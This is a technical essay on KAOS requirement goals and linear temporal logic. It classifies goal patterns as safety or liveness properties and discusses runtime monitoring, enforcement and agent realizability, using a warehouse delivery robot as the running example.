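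The timing of the trigger matters too. In the earlier behaviour, people walk into an aisle where the robot already is, and the robot is out one second later. In the new behaviour, people are in the aisle at position 2 and the robot joins them at position 3. The goal staff ⇒ ¬aisle fails in both cases. The goal staff ⇒ ○¬aisle, which gives the robot one step to react, holds in the earlier behaviour and fails in the new one. The second goal is more useful if the analyst wants to require only what the robot can do by itself. But it allows the robot and people to share the aisle for one second, when someone could get hurt. It also keeps the robot out for one second after the people have left, which staff ⇒ ¬aisle does not.

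W does not require the release condition to occur, whereas U ("until") does:

P U Q is equivalent to (P W Q) ∧ ◊Q

Suppose a robot's battery is low and its charger is broken. If the robot stays in its dock forever, it satisfies low ⇒ docked W charged but violates low ⇒ docked U charged, because the U formula also includes the Achieve goal low ⇒ ◊charged. Using U therefore makes the robot responsible for getting charged as well as for staying docked. Writing these requirements as separate goals makes it easier to assign them to different agents.

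One of van Lamsweerde's proofs shows why W is often enough. It derives TrainProgress from three subgoals, of which only TrainWaiting contains a W. TrainWaiting requires a train to stay on its block unless it reaches the next one. The train therefore either stays until it reaches the next block, which meets the parent goal, or stays forever. If it stays, it is still on its block when the signal turns to "go", and another subgoal guarantees that the signal will. The remaining subgoal requires the train to move to the next block at "go", so the parent goal holds in this case too.

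If the analyst wrote TrainWaiting with U, that subgoal alone would guarantee the parent goal, that the train reaches the next block. The other two subgoals would then be redundant, but KAOS requires every subgoal in a refinement to be necessary.

Release conditions also cause trouble at the moment they occur. Letier and van Lamsweerde discuss a room light that must stay on from the time the first person enters until the last person leaves. Their formula is

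first entry ⇒ ○(light on W (last exit ∧ light on))

The plain pattern would use "last exit" alone as the release condition. But T W N requires T only in the states before N, so the light could already be off in the state where the last person leaves. Adding "light on" to the release condition keeps the light on in that state too. The leading ○ gives the controller one step to react, since it can't detect the first entry and switch on the light in the same state.

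As Letier and van Lamsweerde point out, the formula doesn't require anyone to turn off the light after the last exit. A light that stays on all night satisfies it. To save electricity, the analyst has to add a Cease goal, such as last exit ⇒ ◊¬(light on), probably with a deadline.

A trigger that outlasts the release condition can cancel the release. Suppose the robot should stay docked when its battery is low unless an order comes in, and the analyst writes low ⇒ docked W order. When an order arrives, the robot may leave in that state. One second later, the order event is over but the battery is still low. The thick arrow applies at every position, so the low battery triggers the goal again and the robot must be back in its dock, which makes the release useless in practice.

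The analyst probably meant the demand to begin at the moment the battery runs low. Van Lamsweerde's @ operator expresses this as @low ⇒ docked W order. An order then ends the demand until the battery has recovered and run low again. The problem doesn't arise in low ⇒ docked W charged, because a charged battery isn't low, so the trigger no longer holds when the release occurs.

### Where the sources disagree

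The patterns vary between KAOS papers, even those by the same people. In his 2001 tutorial, van Lamsweerde gives Maintain as □(P → Q) and Avoid as □(P → ¬Q), with P as the trigger and Q as the target. Neither formula has a release condition, although his description in words includes one, requiring the target to hold in every future state "unless some other property holds". The waiting goal for trains in the same paper is a Maintain goal whose formula uses the W operator.

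The words and the formula also differ on when Q must hold. "In every future state" suggests P ⇒ □Q, while the formula requires Q only in states where P holds. The formula is clearly right for the rule that a train keeps to the speed limit of the track it is on. Under P ⇒ □Q, a train would have to keep to the limit of every piece of track it had ever used, even after leaving it.

By 2007, the explanation of the keywords no longer includes a trigger. Van Lamsweerde writes that Achieve[P] indicates ◊≤T P, where T is now a time limit rather than the target, and that Avoid[P] indicates □¬P. Reading the missing trigger as "always true" does not change the meaning of Avoid, but it does change the meaning of Achieve. Taken literally, ◊≤T P requires P once, within T of the start, whereas with a trigger that is always true, P would have to recur within every period of length T. Van Lamsweerde's own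 example fits neither reading because it has an explicit trigger: whenever a train is on a block, it reaches the next block within T. The short form is therefore best read as a reminder of the formula's general shape.

The formula C ⇒ ○T is the hardest to classify. The 2002 and 2007 papers both list it under Achieve and call the matching pattern for deriving operations "Immediate Achieve". But the 2002 paper's main example of this pattern is a goal that Letier and van Lamsweerde name Maintain[PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected], which requires a mine pump's switch to be on in the state after the high-water flag is on. Later in the same paper, they use the name Achieve for an autopilot goal of the same form, which requires a flight mode to be on in the state after the pilot presses a button. In 2007, van Lamsweerde applies the pattern to what he calls a safety goal, which requires that the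 signal for an occupied block not be at "go" in the next state.

The formula is the same in both cases, and the names reflect what the analyst had in mind. The length of the trigger could plausibly explain the choice of name, though neither paper gives an explanation. High water usually lasts for many states, and each of them requires the pump to be on one step later, so the pump is in effect maintained on throughout the flood, apart from a possible delay at the beginning. The button press lasts only an instant and requires one change of mode, which looks like an achievement.

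The taxonomy separates two formulas that are nearly the same. Negating both conditions in C ⇒ ○T gives ¬C ⇒ ○¬T, which means that if C doesn't hold now, T doesn't hold next. Apart from its effect at position 0, this is the same as T ⇒ ●C, which the taxonomy places under Maintain and Avoid. So "a press of the button starts the machine in the next state" is on the Achieve side, while "without a press of the button, the machine is off in the next state" is on the Maintain side. This matches how people think about the two requirements, but logically both restrict pairs of neighbouring states, and a single bad pair violates either.

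The confusion has spread to outside readers such as Joochim and Poppleton, who list C ⇒ ○T under Achieve and Cease and describe these as the categories for liveness properties. A liveness property can never be violated by a finite beginning, but this immediate pattern is permanently violated if C holds and T does not hold in the next state.

Ellis and colleagues use the Achieve keyword even more broadly. The top goal of their watchdog timer is Achieve[Alarm iff no Heartbeat provided within t time], where "iff" means "if and only if". The "if" half requires an alarm when the signal stops, and the "only if" half forbids false alarms, a requirement that would normally be an Avoid goal. An early version of the "only if" half allowed the device to raise an alarm right after it started, before the other system had a chance to send a signal. Ellis and colleagues found this fault with a model checker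 and added a requirement that the alarm stay off for an initial period. The resulting leaf goal, Achieve[Initialize to Reset], is also labeled Achieve.

These inconsistencies are minor for most purposes, because the formula determines what a goal requires. They matter more when an analyst has only the keyword or uses it to search a pattern library. Someone who looks under Maintain for the pump goal won't find the pattern that fits it. That pattern includes the condition that nobody may switch the pump off while the water is high, which analysts tend to forget.

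## Which goals are safety properties and which are liveness properties

Writers on KAOS often match its goal categories to safety and liveness, two classes of property from the theory of concurrent programs. Joochim and Poppleton, for example, use Achieve and Cease goals for liveness properties and Maintain and Avoid goals for safety properties. This matching is correct for the simplest formula in each category, but wrong for an Achieve goal with a deadline, a Maintain goal that tolerates lapses, and a few others. The class matters because it determines what kind of proof a goal needs and whether someone watching the system could ever be sure that the goal has failed.

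### Bad things and good things

Leslie Lamport introduced the two classes in 1977, in a paper on proving multiprocess programs correct. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Which description seems to fit a goal depends heavily on how the goal is worded. "Every order eventually leads to a delivery" sounds like liveness, while "no order ever goes without a delivery" sounds like safety, yet both describe the same behaviours.

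In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) replaced the wording with a test on the finite beginnings of behaviours. They treat a property as a set of behaviours and count something as a bad thing only if it is irremediable, meaning that no continuation can make up for it. In the definitions below, α is any finite sequence of states, β is any infinite one, and αβ is α followed by β.

- P is a safety property if every behaviour outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
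- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

The delivery goal is a liveness property under either wording. An order that has waited a year may still be delivered tomorrow, so no finite wait makes the goal impossible to meet.

A good thing need not happen at an identifiable moment, unlike a bad thing, which always does. Alpern and Schneider's example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so no single step can satisfy it.

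The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the set of all behaviours, which requires nothing. If a safety property excludes any behaviour, that behaviour has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to satisfy the property, and a liveness property has no such prefixes.

### Splitting a property in two

Many properties belong to neither class. Total correctness, for example, requires a program to stop with the right answer. It combines a safety property (the program never stops with a wrong answer) with a liveness property (the program stops). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

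The proof builds both parts from the property P. The safety part S contains every behaviour whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. The liveness part L contains P and every behaviour outside S. A behaviour in both S and L must therefore be in P.

S is a safety property because any behaviour outside it has a beginning with no continuation in P, and such a beginning has no continuation in S either. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

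The safety part of docked U charged is docked W charged, because as long as the robot stays docked, the battery might still fill up later. The liveness part that the proof constructs is ◊(charged ∨ ¬docked). A robot can satisfy this formula by leaving the dock before the battery is charged, but the safety part excludes that. The more natural ◊charged works equally well as the liveness part, so a property can be split in more than one way.

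Software can also carry out the split. According to Manolios and Trefler's short history of the subject, Alpern and Schneider later showed how to divide a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences, into two automata, one for the safety part and one for the liveness part.

The two parts need different proofs. For a safety property, an engineer typically finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every operation preserves. For a liveness property, the engineer finds a measure of how far the system is from the good thing, then shows that the measure keeps falling and cannot fall forever. To prove that the robot delivers, the engineer might count the metres left on its route. An invariant alone wouldn't be enough, because a robot standing still preserves every invariant about its position.

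Combining two safety properties with "and" always gives a safety property, but combining two liveness properties may not give a liveness property. "The robot is eventually docked for good" and "the robot is eventually out of its dock for good" are both liveness properties, yet no behaviour satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider, whose proof used Gordon Plotkin's topological description of the two classes, report that he was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason. Two ordinary Achieve goals can't conflict in this way if each target is possible and nothing in the environment interferes, since the system can alternate between the targets forever.

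### Which formulas belong where

The formula C ⇒ T W N fails exactly when C holds at some position i, T is false at some position j ≥ i, and N holds nowhere from i to j. The states up to j establish the failure and no later state can undo it, so the formula is a safety property. C ⇒ T and C ⇒ □T are special cases of it, so they are safety properties too. The argument holds for any T, so it also covers the Avoid patterns.

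The formula C ⇒ ○T is also a safety property, whether the analyst has labelled the goal Achieve or Maintain. It is violated whenever C holds in one state and T doesn't hold in the next, so two consecutive states are enough to show a failure.

Any finite beginning can be extended to satisfy ◊T by adding a state in which T holds. Repeating that state forever also satisfies C ⇒ ◊T, because T then holds after every earlier occurrence of C and at the same time as any later one. Both formulas are therefore liveness properties, and the same argument with ¬T in place of T shows that Cease goals are too.

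These arguments assume that T is satisfiable, meaning that at least one state makes it true. If T is impossible, C ⇒ ◊T reduces to □¬C, which is a safety property, because the goal can be met only if C never holds. For example, a shop that promises to deliver a product that does not exist has, in effect, an Avoid goal of never accepting orders for it.

The formula C ⇒ T U N combines the safety property C ⇒ T W N with the liveness property C ⇒ ◊N, and is in general neither a safety property nor a liveness property itself. With low ⇒ docked U charged, leaving the dock early is a violation that nothing later can repair, but no finite wait at a broken charger proves a violation. In special cases the formula reduces to one of the two properties, such as the liveness property when T is always true.

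Maintenance in the everyday sense often allows lapses. A working thermostat satisfies the goal cold ⇒ ◊¬cold, which is equivalent to □◊¬cold, "again and again, the room is not cold". In general, □◊T is a liveness property because T can return after any finite lapse. Someone who writes "maintain 19 degrees" and means what a thermostat does has therefore stated a liveness property, which even a month of freezing temperatures would not violate.

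### When success becomes certain

Safety and liveness properties differ in whether failure can become certain. A goal to deliver one parcel and a goal to deliver all future orders are both liveness properties, although the first is finished once the parcel arrives and the second never is. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) separate such cases by how many of a behaviour's finite beginnings must meet a condition p, which may refer only to the present and the past.

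| Class | Beginnings that must meet p | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | □p |
| Guarantee | at least one | ◊p |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | □◊p |
| Persistence | all except finitely many | ◊□p |

The goal ◊delivered is a guarantee property. Once the delivery happens, nothing can spoil the success.

The goal order ⇒ ◊delivered is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when no order is waiting for a delivery at infinitely many positions. In the worked behaviour with two orders, an observer couldn't declare the goal met even after the delivery at position 6, since another order might arrive at position 100 and wait forever.

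The difference comes from the "always" in the thick arrow, since the thin-arrow version, order → ◊delivered, is a guarantee property.

Alpern and Schneider noticed the same difference when they considered a narrower definition, absolute liveness. Under it, adding any finite prefix to a behaviour that satisfies the property must produce another behaviour that satisfies it. ◊T meets this condition, but C ⇒ ◊T does not, because a behaviour with no orders and no deliveries satisfies the goal but violates it if a single order is added at the start. Alpern and Schneider rejected the narrower definition because it would exclude guaranteed service, a standard example of liveness.

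Manna and Pnueli's classes overlap. Every safety property and every guarantee property is also a recurrence property and a persistence property, so the useful label is the lowest class that fits. Negating a safety property gives a guarantee property, and negating a recurrence property gives a persistence property, and vice versa. Two further classes are obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties using "and", "or" and "not", and reactivity properties, which combine recurrence and persistence properties in the same way.

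A property's place in this hierarchy does not determine whether it is a liveness property. For example, docked U charged is a guarantee property, because once the battery fills up in the dock, nothing that happens later can violate it. But it is not a liveness property, because after leaving the dock too early, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal formulas and automata, sorts the 55 pattern formulas of Dwyer and colleagues by their lowest class: 37 safety, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. The 55 formulas include each pattern in several scopes, such as "throughout" or "before event R", and each formula counts once, however often people use it. The large number of safety formulas is therefore compatible with Response being by far the most common pattern in their survey. The scope can also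 change a pattern's class. If each order must be delivered before the shop closes, the closing acts as a deadline, and closing with an order still waiting can't be remedied later.

### Why a deadline changes the class

In the behaviour with two orders, the goal order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered has already failed at position 4, three seconds after the first order. The goal without a deadline can still be met at that point, and the robot later meets it.

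The same reasoning applies to any trigger and deadline. If C holds at some position and T is false from there through the deadline, nothing that happens later can satisfy the goal. Every bounded Achieve goal is therefore a safety property, however distant the deadline.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that this holds because time keeps advancing. Without that assumption, the result fails. The KAOS papers build the assumption in, because each step lasts one unit of time, so an infinite behaviour passes every deadline. Henzinger's 1991 thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, uses a more general model in which every state carries a time stamp and several states may share one. This is convenient for simultaneous events, but the clock then need not advance from one state to the next, even in an infinite sequence.

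Suppose the robot's log takes its time stamps from a clock that has stopped at noon. An order arrives, and entry after entry follows with the same time stamp and no delivery. The robot violates the three-second goal if this continues forever, but no finite part of the log proves it, since a delivery stamped "noon" could always come next. The class of the goal depends on what the clock may do:

| Assumption about the clock | Class of order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered |
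|---|---|
| It may do anything, even run backwards | liveness |
| It never runs backwards but may stop | neither |
| It never runs backwards and eventually passes every time | safety |

If the clock can run backwards, even a very late delivery can receive an early enough timestamp, so any beginning of a log can still be continued in a way that meets the goal. If the clock can stop but not run backwards, a log can no longer meet the goal once it has a timestamp past the deadline and the order is still undelivered, but the log with the stopped clock never reaches that point.

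A clock can advance at every step and still never reach one second, for example by showing ½, ¾, ⅞ of a second and so on. Henzinger excludes such "Zeno" behaviours by requiring the time stamps to grow beyond every bound.

Because bounded response is a safety property, it can be proved by the methods for safety, which are often simpler. Henzinger recommends doing this but still writing the requirement in the style of a liveness property, which is often easier to understand. For the robot, an engineer could add a timer that starts with each order and prove the invariant that no waiting order's timer exceeds three seconds.

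### Dead ends in the environment

Henzinger defines both classes relative to a set A of possible behaviours. P is a safety property relative to A if every behaviour in A that violates P has a finite beginning with no continuation in A that satisfies P. P is a liveness property relative to A if every finite beginning of a behaviour in A has a continuation in A that satisfies P. A can express the progress of time or the domain properties of a KAOS model.

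The Achieve goal order ⇒ ◊delivered is a liveness property if any state can follow any other, but real warehouses restrict which states can follow which. Suppose a robot with a flat battery can't move and is never recharged. Once the battery goes flat with an order waiting, no possible continuation contains a delivery. The goal can no longer be met after finitely many steps, even though it has no deadline, so it isn't a liveness property relative to this warehouse.

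Whether the Achieve goal is a safety property relative to the warehouse depends on the other ways the robot can fail. If the robot can recharge at its dock, it could drive back and forth forever without delivering anything, and that failure never becomes certain. The goal is then neither a safety property nor a liveness property. If there is no charger, every behaviour ends with a flat battery, so every violation becomes certain at some point and the goal is a safety property.

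Henzinger proves that a safety property remains one when A, the set of possible behaviours, shrinks. A liveness property may not remain one, because the smaller set may lack any continuation that satisfies the property after some beginning. Learning more about an environment can therefore move a goal from liveness towards safety, but not the other way. "Achieve means liveness" is best read as a claim about the formula alone, without any description of the environment.

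Dead ends also affect how a specification's goals work together. A robot might check only its safety goals at each step and leave the deliveries for later. If those goals allow it to enter the aisle with too little charge to get back, it can obey them all and still "paint itself into a corner", as Henzinger puts it. He calls a safety part and a liveness part congruous if every finite beginning that satisfies the safety part has a continuation that satisfies both.

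Every property has a congruous definition, and the proof resembles that of the decomposition theorem. The safety part must exclude every beginning from which success is no longer possible. In KAOS, the analyst would look for situations in which an Achieve goal can no longer be met and write Avoid goals for them. For the robot, one such goal might be to avoid being away from the dock with too little charge to return. Such restrictions always exist, but they may be difficult to find, and the robot may not be able to enforce them alone.

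### The formulas compared

The classifications in the table hold when C, T and N concern single states and can be true or false independently of one another, every step takes one unit of time, and the environment has no dead ends. The hierarchy column gives the lowest of Manna and Pnueli's classes that fits in general.

| Formula | Usual category | Safety or liveness | Place in the hierarchy | When failure becomes certain |
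|---|---|---|---|---|
| ◊T | Achieve, once | liveness | guarantee | never |
| C ⇒ ◊T | Achieve | liveness | recurrence | never |
| C ⇒ ◊¬T | Cease | liveness | recurrence | never |
| C ⇒ ◊≤d T | Achieve with a deadline | safety | safety | when the deadline passes |
| C ⇒ ○T | Achieve or Maintain | safety | safety | one step after C |
| C ⇒ T | Maintain | safety | safety | in the state where C holds without T |
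| C ⇒ □T | Maintain | safety | safety | when T first fails after C |
| C ⇒ T W N | Maintain | safety | safety | when T fails before N occurs |
| T ⇒ ●C | Maintain or Avoid | safety | safety | when T holds without C one step earlier |
| C ⇒ T U N | Maintain combined with Achieve | neither | recurrence | when T fails before N occurs, but never if the system just waits for N |
| □◊T | Maintain, tolerating lapses | liveness | recurrence | never |
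| ◊□T | Achieve, for good | liveness | persistence | never |

### Goals that measure

The table has no row for Optimize goals, because they rank behaviours. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) extend safety and liveness to measures that assign a value, such as a number of seconds, to each behaviour. They imagine an observer who watches a behaviour step by step and tries to refute claims of the form "the value is at least v". A measure is a safety property if the observer can refute every false claim after finitely many steps. It is a liveness property if at least one false claim can never be refuted, however long the observer watches. Co-safety and co-liveness are the corresponding terms for claims of the form "the value is at most v".

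For response times, the classification depends on the measure. The shortest delivery time is a safety property because one delivery in three seconds refutes the claim that it is at least five seconds. The longest delivery time is a co-safety property because one slower delivery refutes the claim that it is at most three seconds. This last claim is the bounded Achieve goal discussed earlier, so the two theories agree.

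The average delivery time over an infinite behaviour is both a liveness and a co-liveness property. After any finite record, later deliveries can still raise or lower the average to any value, so the observer can never refute a claim that it is above or below a given value. Satisfying order ⇒ ◊delivered doesn't guarantee a finite average, because every order can lead to a delivery while the delays keep growing without bound.

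The decomposition theorem also carries over. Henzinger and colleagues prove that every such measure is, on each behaviour, the minimum of a safety measure and a liveness measure. If the only values are 0 for "violated" and 1 for "satisfied", the minimum is 1 exactly when both parts are satisfied, so taking the minimum is the same as Alpern and Schneider's intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

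The choice of measure for an Optimize goal determines what a finite record can establish. "Deliver as fast as possible" could refer to the average or to the worst case. If a company promises a worst-case delivery time, the first late delivery shows that it has broken the promise. The long-run average can only be estimated, and that requires a further assumption, such as that next year's orders will resemble this year's.

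## Which goals can be monitored, enforced or assigned to one agent

A temporal formula is true or false of an infinite behaviour, but anyone watching a warehouse has only ever seen finitely many steps of it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, handle this with three verdicts. Their monitor, a program that checks a formula while the system runs, gives one of them after every step:

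- true, if every continuation of the behaviour so far satisfies the formula
- false, if no continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

In the robot's second worked behaviour, orders arrive at positions 1 and 4, the robot joins people in the aisle at position 3, and it delivers at position 6. Monitors for four goals would give these verdicts:

| Goal | Positions 0–2 | Position 3 | Positions 4–5 | From position 6 |
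|---|---|---|---|---|
| staff ⇒ ¬aisle | inconclusive | false | false | false |
| order ⇒ ◊delivered | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered | inconclusive | inconclusive | false | false |
| ◊delivered | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | true |

The monitor for a single delivery can never reach "false", and the monitor for the Avoid goal can never reach "true" because the robot could always enter a busy aisle later.

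A monitor for order ⇒ ◊delivered can never determine whether the goal is satisfied or violated, so there is no point in running it. After any finite behaviour, the goal still holds if the robot delivers at every step from then on, and it fails if another order arrives and the robot never delivers again. The same argument applies to any goal C ⇒ ◊T, as long as C can occur without T.

With a deadline, the monitor only has to store how long the oldest waiting order has waited, since one delivery satisfies every waiting order. For a three-second deadline it needs five states: no order waiting, an order that has waited zero, one or two seconds, and failure. A one-year deadline would also make the goal checkable, but the monitor might not detect a violation until a year after the order.

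### Which formulas ever get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a finite beginning "ugly" if no further steps can lead to "true" or "false", and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. All safety properties and all guarantee properties are monitorable. Some other properties are too, such as low ⇒ docked U charged, which requires a robot with a low battery to stay docked until the battery is full. This goal has no ugly beginnings because, if it hasn't already failed, the robot could still make it fail by leaving its dock with a low battery.

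If the monitor of a safety property stays inconclusive forever, the behaviour satisfies the property. This does not hold for the goal low ⇒ docked U charged. A robot that waits forever at a broken charger violates the goal, but the monitor stays inconclusive, as it does for a robot that charges normally.

To see how often this matters, Bauer and colleagues built monitors for formulas from the collection behind Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. Of the 108 formulas that the collection lists as LTL, 97 were usable. For 43 of these (44, according to another passage in the article), the monitor had a single state and its verdict was always inconclusive. The other 54 were all monitorable. The number of inconclusive monitors is unsurprising, since Response was the most common pattern in the survey and has the form C ⇒ ◊T. Many of the engineers presumably had a time limit in mind and left it out. *From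 LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) instead changes the semantics of the formulas so that more of them become monitorable.

The software builds a monitor from two Büchi automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. In each automaton, it marks the states from which some infinite continuation is still acceptable. It then feeds the observed behaviour to both. The verdict is "false" once the formula's automaton can no longer be in any marked state, and "true" once this happens to the negation's automaton. Each verdict therefore comes as early as the observed behaviour and the formula alone allow. In theory, the monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for the 54 monitorable formulas it always had fewer states than the two automata together.

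A monitor that works from the formula alone can miss that a goal has become unachievable. In a warehouse where a robot with a flat battery never moves again, a waiting order may be impossible to deliver, but the monitor still treats delivery as a possible continuation. A monitor also checks only the behaviour it observes, not everything the system could do. However, it works on systems whose internal design is unknown, whereas model checking needs a model.

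### Why KAOS goals need monitors

A proof that the requirements establish a goal depends on expectations about people and devices, which may be false. Van Lamsweerde warns that the first goals analysts write down are often too ideal, and that unexpected or malicious behaviour is likely to violate them. KAOS researchers addressed running systems early on in *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (1998), by Feather, Fickas, van Lamsweerde and Ponsard. As its title indicates, the paper is about bringing a system's requirements and its actual behaviour back into agreement.

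An analyst can also add goals for detecting failed expectations. In van Lamsweerde's railway model, the goal of stopping trains at stop signals depends partly on the driver, so he adds a goal of regularly checking that the driver is responsive.

Such checks need a time limit. Ellis and colleagues describe a check on the Voyager spacecraft. The attitude control computer sent a signal every two seconds unless its self-tests failed, and after about ten seconds of silence, a second computer switched control to a backup. If the requirement had only been that another signal eventually arrives, no length of silence would have violated it.

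### Stopping a program and editing its actions

A monitor that can intervene may be able to prevent a violation instead of just recording it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems do. He shows that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, because of three limits on what it can do:

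1. It has to judge each execution by itself. This already excludes some policies, such as a ban on leaking information from one variable to another, because whether a value reveals anything depends on what the program would have done in other executions.
2. It cannot count on future steps. If it let an unacceptable beginning pass because later steps might make up for it, the program could halt before taking them. Once it rejects a beginning, it must therefore reject every continuation too.
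3. It has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps, or it would never intervene.

Together, these conditions describe a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is that a program may not send messages after reading a file, which in KAOS would be an Avoid goal. In another example, about availability, requiring that nobody waits longer than a set maximum for a resource is a safety property, but requiring only that nobody waits forever is not, so no such mechanism can enforce it.

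Schneider points out that the converse is false, because there are safety properties that these mechanisms cannot enforce either. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the step that would violate it. Suppose a monitor can only switch the robot off. If the robot is about to drive into an aisle with people in it, switching it off prevents a violation of staff ⇒ ¬aisle. But if people walk into an aisle where the robot already is, switching it off doesn't prevent the violation, because the robot stays in the aisle. The monitor is even less suited to enforcing the delivery deadline, because time keeps passing and a robot without power cannot deliver anything.

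Some monitors can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. The standard model of such a monitor, the edit automaton, can therefore enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose an online shop's software must eventually dispatch the goods, with no deadline, whenever it charges a customer. The monitor can hold back each charge until the software dispatches the goods, and then let both go through. If the software never dispatches them, the charge never goes through, so the goal is not violated.

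This only works for actions that can be delayed, and only if the shop's software keeps running while the charge is on hold. A monitor can't hold back an order that a customer has already placed, or insert a delivery that the robot hasn't made.

### Goals that one agent can realize

Before assigning a goal to one agent, KAOS analysts need a test of whether that agent can satisfy it. Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an agent by the variables it monitors, the variables it controls and a transition system. The transition system defines the permitted initial values of the controlled variables and, for every sequence of states so far, the values they may take next. To avoid interference, no two agents control the same variable.

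A goal is realizable by an agent if some transition system for that agent produces exactly the behaviours that the goal allows:

Beh(agent) = Beh(goal)

This is stricter than the condition for satisfying a goal, which only requires the system's behaviours to be among the allowed ones. Suppose the robot has no sensor for people. It could still guarantee staff ⇒ ○¬aisle by never entering the aisle, but this would also rule out trips through an empty aisle, which the goal permits. The equality prevents an analyst from assigning the goal to a robot that can meet it only in this way. The finished robot may still be more restricted than any one goal requires, since it usually has several to meet.

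Letier and van Lamsweerde identify five causes of unrealizability. In the examples below, the robot monitors orders and its battery, and at each step it chooses to be in the aisle, at the dock or elsewhere. The examples ignore travel time to keep the causes distinct.

| Cause | Goal for the robot | Problem | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | staff ⇒ ○¬aisle | It has no sensor for people. | Add a sensor. |
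| Lack of controllability | aisle ⇒ ○¬staff | It can't make people leave. | Have it sound a horn, and expect people to leave when they hear it. |
| Reference to the future | Be docked whenever no order will arrive in the next minute. | It can't know which orders will arrive. | Use an earlier sign of the event, or weaken the timing. |
| External unachievability | Within a minute of an order, pick up an item that was on the shelf. | The shelf may be empty. | Keep the shelf stocked, or make an exception for empty shelves. |
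| Unbounded achievement | low ⇒ ◊docked | It can put off docking at every step. | Add a deadline, or require docking in the next state. |

Reference to the future also includes goals that require an agent to react in the same state as the event it reacts to. The goal staff ⇒ ¬aisle is unrealizable even for a robot with a perfect sensor, because the robot would have to be out of the aisle in the same state in which people appear, and an agent's next values can depend only on what it has already observed. Letier and van Lamsweerde make the same point about train doors that must be closed whenever the train is moving. Allowing one step of delay, as in staff ⇒ ○¬aisle, solves the problem.

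Several causes of unrealizability often occur together. The goal of mobilising a nearby ambulance within three minutes of an urgent call is unrealizable for the dispatching software because the software can't observe where the incident and the ambulances really are, it can't make an ambulance set off, and there may be no ambulance nearby.

Letier and van Lamsweerde deal with these problems in turn. A control assistant records each incident on a form, and the software issues allocation orders that the ambulance crews are expected to follow. A new Maintain goal requires that an available ambulance can always reach any location within 11 minutes. The software then only has to allocate an ambulance that its records show to be suitable, if there is one.

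The software's goal now refers to records instead of ambulances, so the system also depends on goals that require the records to be accurate. Letier and van Lamsweerde say that specifications often neglect such accuracy goals and that problems with these goals cause many serious accidents.

### Why an unbounded Achieve goal is not realizable

The fifth cause is different, because the robot in the example can see its battery and can dock at any time. The obstacle is that the runs of a transition system always form a safety property. If a behaviour is not a run, it has a first step that the system's rules forbid, and nothing after that step can make it a run. The goal low ⇒ ◊docked isn't a safety property, so the set of behaviours that satisfy it cannot equal the set of runs of a transition system.

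Suppose a goal requires a robot with a low battery to dock eventually, but allows any finite delay. To allow every behaviour the goal allows, the robot's rules must let it wait one more step, however long it has already waited. But rules that always allow another step of waiting also allow it to wait forever, which the goal forbids. Rules that force the robot to dock within a hundred steps would exclude a delay of 101 steps, which the goal allows. If the goal itself sets a deadline of a hundred steps, the rules can allow exactly the behaviours that the goal allows.

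Letier and van Lamsweerde define the fifth cause as a goal that doesn't constrain the agent's finite behaviours, but one of their two example patterns, P ⇒ Q U T, does constrain them. Their outline of the proof that the list is complete also relies on the remaining goals not being liveness properties, but the proof requires them to be safety properties.

Some goals are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the robot must drive slowly from the step after its battery runs low until it docks: low ⇒ ○(slow U docked). Driving fast before docking violates this goal immediately, so the goal constrains finite behaviours, and none of the five causes applies as worded. But a robot that drives slowly forever without docking also violates the goal, and no finite part of its behaviour proves the violation, so no transition system can match the goal. The condition should be that the goal is not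 a safety property. The original wording looks like a slip in a shortened presentation, since the paper leaves the full proof to Letier's thesis, and van Lamsweerde's later summary describes the cause as a target in the unbounded future, which also covers the "until" pattern.

"Unrealizable" is misleading here, since a robot that docks as soon as its battery runs low satisfies low ⇒ ◊docked. An older definition of realizability by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, which Letier and van Lamsweerde discuss, requires only that a program's behaviours lie within the specification, which this robot's do. The result also depends on using plain transition systems. If the rules could include a fairness condition, such as one that rules out postponing docking forever, the runs could match the goal exactly. The stricter definition is still useful in practice, because under it the analyst must set a deadline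 before making any agent responsible for the goal.

### Tasks that end

Some behaviours have a last step, such as a single errand or a shift in the warehouse. Hans Kamp interpreted LTL over finite sequences in 1968, and in 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi established the finite version now usually called LTLf. LTLf keeps LTL's operators but limits them to positions up to the last one. □P means that P holds at every position from now to the last, and ◊P means that P holds at at least one of those positions.

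An "eventually" goal can therefore fail. If the robot's shift ends at position 5, both orders are still waiting and order ⇒ ◊delivered is false, but if it ends at position 6, the goal is true. The end of the shift acts as a deadline, although nobody has to know the time in advance. An order that arrives in the last state must be delivered in that same state, so the warehouse should stop taking orders shortly before the shift ends.

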